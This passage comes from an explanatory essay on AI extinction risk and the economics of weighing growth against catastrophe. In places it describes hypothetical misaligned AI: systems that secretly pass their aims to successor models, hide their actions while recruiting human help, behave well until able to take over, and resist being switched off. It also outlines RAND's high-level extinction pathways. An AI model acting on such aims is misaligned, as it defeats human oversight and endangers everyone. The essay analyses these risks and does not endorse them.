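Bigger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from systems capable enough to cause harm but too weak to cause a catastrophe. Lessons from one model should mostly carry over to a slightly more capable one, but they would be much less reliable after a hundredfold jump. Yudkowsky and Soares put great weight on this problem. They argue that people can experiment with weaker AI as often as they like, but the first system able to take over must already have the right goals, because it wouldn't let anyone correct it afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the same belief, that activating a superintelligence before solving alignment can't be undone.

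Finally, one flawed system could shape all its successors. When AI does most of the work of training new models, a misaligned one could secretly give them its own aims, and people might have no uncorrupted model left to check them with. Growiec and Prettner describe the industry's main plan as a chain in which each generation of AI helps to train and supervise the next. If each handover had a 99 percent chance of preserving good goals, and nobody could repair a failure, the chance that the goals survived 50 handovers would be about 60 percent. (Human checks between generations would improve this, but an explosion leaves less time for them.)

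Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of AI research matters much less than this suggests, because the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, and hospitals, banks and governments adopt new technology slowly. That seems right for hospitals, but an AI company can start using a new model to design the next one the same day, without waiting for customers or regulators. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore recommends that governments prepare now to halt dangerous AI work, while they still can.

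### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Humans live on every continent and in extremely varied conditions, so killing all of them would be difficult even for a very capable enemy. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined how AI might do it. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer summarises the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

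The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they reached, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that isolated themselves.

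Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make every year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to get that much gas made and released without international inspectors stopping it.

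The team decided that for any of these plans to succeed, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. They thought each plan would be immensely difficult and none could happen by accident. But they found it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. The team could not uphold its original hypothesis, and Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

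The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study is too sceptical, given that many leading AI researchers have warned of extinction, and discourages a pause in AI development. Researchers' warnings don't show that the analysis is wrong. A better criticism is that the team studied threats people already know about, while a superintelligence might invent others. Nobody can test that possibility, so it should probably lower confidence in the study's conclusions but not replace them.

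An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep them alive until robots could do the work. An industrial explosion would remove that reason, because once robots ran the mines and factories, the AI would already control the physical systems and could carry on without people. It could also cause extinction without wanting to, because the waste heat from its power stations could keep rising for as long as people were trying to adapt.

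The years after an industrial explosion therefore look more dangerous than the months after an intelligence explosion. But a superintelligence might still act early if it expected people to switch it off.

### Whether trade or law would protect people

Some economists think a misaligned superintelligence would have better options than killing everyone. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) assumes the AI is greedy and asks what would restrain it. If several superintelligences compete and people can move between them, each has to treat people well enough to keep them. If there is only one, it benefits from whatever people produce, so it would rather tax them than destroy them. Even an AI with no long-term stake might trade rather than steal, because people could refuse to produce more for a thief. Thompson finds that people are worse off in each of these situations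 than in the one before, but that catastrophe isn't inevitable in any of them.

Suppose the people in a valley produce goods worth 100 a year and need 40 to live. An AI that stole everything would get 100 once, while one that took 60 every year would have 120 after two years. But if robots on the same land could produce 1,000 a year, the AI would get 940 a year less by leaving the people there. Thompson's reasoning therefore gives an AI a reason to spare people only while their work is worth more than what else could be done with the resources they use. In Korinek and Suh's model, once all work is automated, a person's work earns no more than a robot's, which may be too little to live on.

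Law might protect people for longer. AI systems with different owners or aims would have reason to make enforceable contracts with one another, and if one of them seized human property, the others might treat that as a threat to their own. But AI systems could easily agree on rules that protected only AI systems. Human societies have often enforced contracts among their own members while taking land from outsiders.

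Both arguments are also stronger if no single AI is dominant. *Why They Disagree* reports the view that competition and freely available models will keep capabilities roughly equal. Growiec and Prettner expect the opposite, because an AI can copy itself onto any hardware it controls, turning a small lead into a large one. They add that even a lasting balance between several AI systems might leave people with few resources and little say.

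### Weapons made by people

Aligning AI to do what its user wants wouldn't prevent misuse, because the user may want to kill people. The main fear is engineered disease. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen if they knew how to make one. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, probably none would do it, but if AI gave the skill to a billion people, about 100 would.

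Rendall and colleagues report a worry that AI could favour attackers by helping governments or small groups invent biological weapons. They also expect a race between the United States and China to encourage more automated weapons and shorter decision times, which could start a war by mistake. RAND's findings suggest that even a full nuclear war would leave survivors, so such a war seems more likely to be a catastrophe than to cause extinction.

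Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, and someone can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. They would rely mainly on other defences, such as checking who orders the materials for a biological weapon. AI can also help defenders find security holes before attackers do or recognise dangerous genetic sequences. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of preparations for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

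*AI is not normal technology* treats biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Physical defences against such an attack would have to cope with very different kinds of disease. A RAND report considers a pathogen that spreads rapidly, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that multiplies in the environment and threatens plants and animals as well as people. The defences it examines include better respirators, air cleaning, detectors that aren't limited to particular pathogens, and protected shelters.

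These defences might matter more for preventing extinction than for preventing a disaster. A single attacker would find it very hard to reach every isolated community, and might well be among the first to die. An AI that continued the attack by itself would remove that obstacle, but it would need most of the abilities on RAND's list.

### Gradual displacement

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a cruel ideology can do only limited harm, because it dies out if it destroys the people who spread it. AI that can replace people in all these roles would weaken this dependence.

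Nobody has to intend human extinction for it to happen. A company that hands more decisions to AI outcompetes one that doesn't, and uses its profits to lobby for rules that favour AI. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, who might otherwise have changed the rules. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its owner's intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition between the owners.

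Growiec and colleagues describe how an AI economy might grow beside the human one if AI systems start to keep their own earnings, either because companies let them or because they take control. An AI that owns the machines would affect people's incomes in the same way as a foreign owner. If AI systems began with 1 percent of all capital and their capital grew by 30 percent a year, while human capital grew by 2 percent, they would own 99 percent after about 38 years. People would then have twice as much capital as they started with, but almost no influence over what the economy produced.

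Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and people could live comfortably through it. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer afford necessities, for example because AI systems have outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

This might happen through competition for farmland. Suppose a hectare produces six tonnes of wheat a year, worth $1,500. If it were covered with the solar film Binder describes, it would generate about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $17,500 even at half a cent each. If we ignore the costs of both uses, the price of wheat would have to rise to nearly 12 times its current level before a farmer earned as much from growing it. Someone who lived on bread alone would then need about $800 a year for wheat instead of $67. Shareholders in the AI companies could easily afford that, but people with no income would starve. Putting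 the film in deserts first could postpone the competition, but at 30 percent growth it would cover a third of the world's land in less than 18 years.

High prices alone probably wouldn't kill everyone. People who owned farms could refuse to sell them, and people who owned enough shares could keep buying food. Displacement could end in extinction only if AI systems or the governments they ran also stopped respecting ownership, or if the AI economy grew until it made the planet uninhabitable. Growiec and colleagues think that conflict over energy, land and minerals could lead a sufficiently capable AI to disregard human property.

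*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because if governments and supply chains stopped working for people, chip factories might stop too, and so might the investment that pays for better AI. A defender would have to argue that AI could keep the factories running by itself, which again depends on how much physical work has been automated. Narayanan and Kapoor consider gradual harms to society extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human survival.

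Abundance might leave people and a powerful AI less to fight over, but nobody can count on it to make their interests compatible. Tyssedal argues that AI can't end scarcity. One fairly clear implication is that if something people need always has another use, a powerful AI always gives something up by leaving it to them.

Whether an AI spares people could still depend on how much it would have to give up. An AI that had spread through the solar system could leave Earth to people and lose almost nothing, since Earth receives only a tiny part of the Sun's energy. If it cared about people even slightly, that might be enough for it to spare them. But it would probably have to build its first factories and power stations on Earth, where sparing people would require it to give up the most. An AI that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to give up even a little for them.

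## Weighing abundance against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers how much risk of extinction is worth taking for the abundance AI could bring. It begins with a deliberately simple case in which running an advanced AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society has to choose how many years to run the AI before switching it off and living on the gains.

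### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones puts the value of a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Another year of running the AI brings a gain of 10 percent of consumption. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 percent. The society should therefore keep going, at least at first. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar, so the expected loss grows. The best time to stop is when

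value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that is when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. The results differ enormously:

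| γ | Years the AI should run | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss in the first year is 12 percent, which is more than the gain, so the society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Since nobody can tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent one, the model can't settle whether to run a real AI, but it shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

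One of them is how rich people already are. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of her life at only two and a half years of her own consumption. Even at a 2 percent yearly risk, she would want to run the AI for more than five years. Most people in the world are poorer than the average American, so they could reasonably accept more risk than Americans would. But they would be taking that risk for growth that might not reach them, and Khosla's condition about politics applies to them too.

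When γ is above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, with γ at 2, an average American now gets 6 units of satisfaction a year, and infinite consumption would bring 7. In a second version of the model, using AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. It is 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year instead of 2, and only 7.1 percent for immediate infinite consumption. By this reckoning, ending scarcity is worth only slightly more than 10 percent growth. When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

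The ceiling depends on the assumption that people's satisfaction is determined by a single quantity, consumption. In the Epoch AI interview, Phil Trammell warns that new goods could make that assumption fail. If people only had more of the old goods, they would have little to gain from further growth and more reason to give up consumption for safety. But AI might invent immortality pills, or implants that give overwhelming joy, and people might then give up less consumption for safety because consumption would be so much better. If such inventions raised the ceiling in Jones's example from 7 to 14, the acceptable risk for reaching it at once would rise from 7 percent to about 54 percent.

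Trammell doesn't recommend that gamble. He hopes growth makes people more cautious, and history mostly supports this, since richer societies have tended to spend a larger share of their income on medicine. But that share has recently fallen a little in the United States and other rich countries, so he doesn't assume the trend will always hold.

### Longer lives and the option of waiting

Jones's results change most when AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks are then as follows:

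| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 27% |

A second car is worth less to its owner than the first, but a second century of life doesn't lose value in this way. Jones says that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how long people can expect to live.

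In the model, giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls to about 3 percent when γ is 2. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because future people would live longer too. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, and someone who only wanted to maximise total welfare would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve that.

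These numbers come from comparing using the AI now with never using it. But a society could also wait until the AI was safer, as Jones acknowledges. In the case with γ at 2, 10 percent growth and longer lives, if the risk today were 10 percent, it would be well below the limit of 29 percent, so using the AI now would be better than giving it up forever. By the same equations, though, waiting ten years would be better still if it cut the risk to 5 percent. The benefits of long life are therefore a much stronger argument against abandoning AI than against delaying it.

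The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many would disagree, because extinction leaves no survivors to rebuild or pass anything on. Ruan (2026) objects more generally in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that models like this leave out much of what makes a life good, including agency, relationships and meaning. Such models would count 200 years of comfortable life under AI systems that people couldn't influence as a complete success.

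Jones also assumes that growth and danger come from the same AI. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy organised around growth makes existential risk worse, and they would rather see companies develop tool-like AI than autonomous agents. If tools could provide most of the new medicine and cheap goods, nobody would need to take Jones's gamble. It is uncertain whether they could, because the ability to carry out long projects without supervision makes agents both useful and dangerous.

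### Paying for safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that somebody will develop the AI anyway. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person of about $85,000.

How much of that to spend depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. In Jones's central case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best amount is 8.3 percent of output. These figures ignore future generations.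 Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the best amount in the central case to 29.5 percent.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, and the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output. In about a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For example, if spending in the central case were five times less effective, it wouldn't be worth spending anything.

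This is the model's weakest point, since nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of output in the face of a 0.3 percent risk of death, but few people would call that response efficient. The calculation makes a stronger case for spending about 1 percent of output than for spending 16 percent. Spending 1 percent would be worthwhile in about two-thirds of the runs.

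Governments could also reduce the risk by slowing the adoption of AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that when a society can learn about a technology's dangers over time, it should adopt the technology gradually at first and then faster. Suppose adopting an AI now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year but a one-in-ten chance of irreversible damage worth 200, and a year of testing would show whether the damage was coming. Waiting gives up the benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20, for a net gain of 10.

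A more productive technology can be a reason to go more slowly. If the AI in the example were twice as powerful and the benefit and the damage both doubled, waiting would be worth 20. If only the benefit doubled, waiting would gain nothing. The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits the case for going more slowly to situations where the damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity. Companies would also adopt the technology too fast if other people bore part of the damage, and a single rule for every industry would usually not be enough to correct this.

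Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for gradual adoption is about misuse, and it applies less well to extinction. Gradual adoption helps only if early use reveals the danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a misaligned AI would behave well until it could take over, years of careful use in hospitals and banks could produce only reassuring evidence. An intelligence explosion would also leave little time between models, so testing them inside the companies that build them would matter more than watching how customers used them.

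### What interest rates could reveal

Investors have money at stake in these questions, so the price of lending might show what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that explosive growth and extinction should both push up the real interest rate. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save for then, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If people save less, borrowers have to offer them more. In the simplest model,

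real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth rate

This is the same γ as in Jones's model. With impatience at 1 percent, no risk of extinction, growth at 2 percent and γ at 1, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone expected growth of 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent. If they instead expected growth of 2 percent and a 10 percent risk of extinction every year, the rate would be 13 percent.

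Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth means higher profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer to look at long-term bonds, especially those whose payments rise with inflation. Using inflation-linked bonds and 30 years of inflation forecasts for 89 countries, they also found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

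Real interest rates in the United States have stayed in the low single digits. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, which is a large change for a central bank but tiny compared with a rise from 3 percent to 31. Rates also move for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real yields jumping after the American "Liberation Day" tariff announcements and again after the war between the United States and Iran began.

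In the online post that came before their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly wrong. Markets may be wrong because investors who correctly predict extinction can't profit from it afterwards. They can gain only by borrowing and spending beforehand, and lenders limit how much they can borrow.

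A third possibility is that investors take AI seriously without being confident about it. A 30-year bond is worth almost nothing to a lender who will by then be dead or unimaginably rich. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of that, she will pay about 10 percent less for the bond. Spread over 30 years, the discount adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly rate:

| Chance of extinction or extreme riches within 30 years | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
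|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't regard an intelligence explosion as nearly certain, but weak evidence against a 10 percent chance. That chance would raise rates by only a third of a point, which a war or a government deficit could easily obscure.

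Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI should raise interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor, has slightly raised his estimate of the natural rate of interest because he expects higher productivity and more demand for investment. Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to hold prices down, which Christensen and Rudebusch interpret as implying a lower natural rate.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds the difficulty that economic growth "is not really one thing". Trammell's point about new goods shows why this matters. If growth meant only more of today's goods, people who expected it would save less. But someone who expected a treatment in 2045 that added 50 years to her life would have a good reason to save for it, and if enough people did the same, interest rates would fall.

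### How bonds react to new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how long-term bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

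The simple formula predicts a rise, since progress in AI should increase expected growth, the risk of extinction or both. Taken literally, the fall means that an average release lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Bond prices can't show whether investors have extinction or abundance in mind. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and explain that they have the same effect, because money is useless to people who are dead or already have everything.

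Each impressive new model is unlikely to have persuaded investors that AI mattered less. Several economists have suggested other explanations, most of which depend on who would own the output. If AI enriches shareholders and threatens wages, workers may want safer savings even as the economy grows faster. Their demand pushes up the price of government bonds, which lowers the yield. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

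Kung and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI makes government debt safer, because faster economic growth would improve the government's finances. Investors would then accept a lower yield without expecting anything bad.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found a pattern that seems to fit the explanation based on ownership. Yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control, but rose when they released models anyone could download. One possible reading is that investors expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely, but the test doesn't show what investors were thinking.

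The theory can also predict high interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people's wealth when advanced AI arrives will determine how much AI labour they control. In the model, competition to be rich by then raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it. Because two models by the same economist produce rates near zero and above 10 percent, an interest rate alone is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI.

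Christensen and Rudebusch add up changes in the natural rate over three-day periods around AI news. In the first half of the decade, these changes added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on which of their four estimates is used, so AI news doesn't explain why the natural rate rose. News about government deficits explains about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is unexplained. There is fairly good evidence that bonds react to AI, but it is far too ambiguous to show whether investors expect abundance or extinction.

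### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys at least include direct questions about extinction, although the wording matters. Chow and colleagues describe a 2022 survey with 738 respondents who had published research on machine learning. The median answer was a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording covers a world in which everyone survives but AI is permanently in charge, so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

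A larger survey in 2023 questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Jones reports a median risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and averages above 10 percent because some respondents gave much higher figures. According to O'Neill and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more, but about two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

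In Jones's model with γ at 2, a true risk of 5 to 10 percent would be too high to accept for 10 percent growth alone, but acceptable if AI also doubled lifespans. Waiting would still be better if a delay could make AI much safer. A researcher who gives the median answer could therefore support building superintelligence eventually but oppose building it now.

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level vary with the question and who answers it. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2062. By April 2026, it was 2032.

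Economists tend to expect less from AI than AI researchers do. In one survey that Chow and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence was before 2050 and economists' was after 2070, though the answers were sensitive to the wording. In a 2023 survey of European economists on how AI would affect global growth over the next decade, 64 percent of respondents chose "increase (to 4-6%)" and 36 percent expected no change. Many of those who chose an increase commented that they expected a smaller one than that, so the 64 percent figure overstates their optimism. None of the options came close to the 30 percent growth that some AI researchers expect if machines can do every job.

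O'Neill and colleagues plot five published views of AI as paths for world output per person to 2050, ranging from an intelligence explosion through modest growth to human extinction. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas had drawn a similar chart for the United States in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025). On one path, AI only helps keep living standards rising at about their usual pace. On another, machines become able to produce everything, scarcity ends and income per person rises steeply. On a third, machines turn against people, humans go extinct and income per person falls to zero. The economists saw little evidence for giving either extreme much weight.
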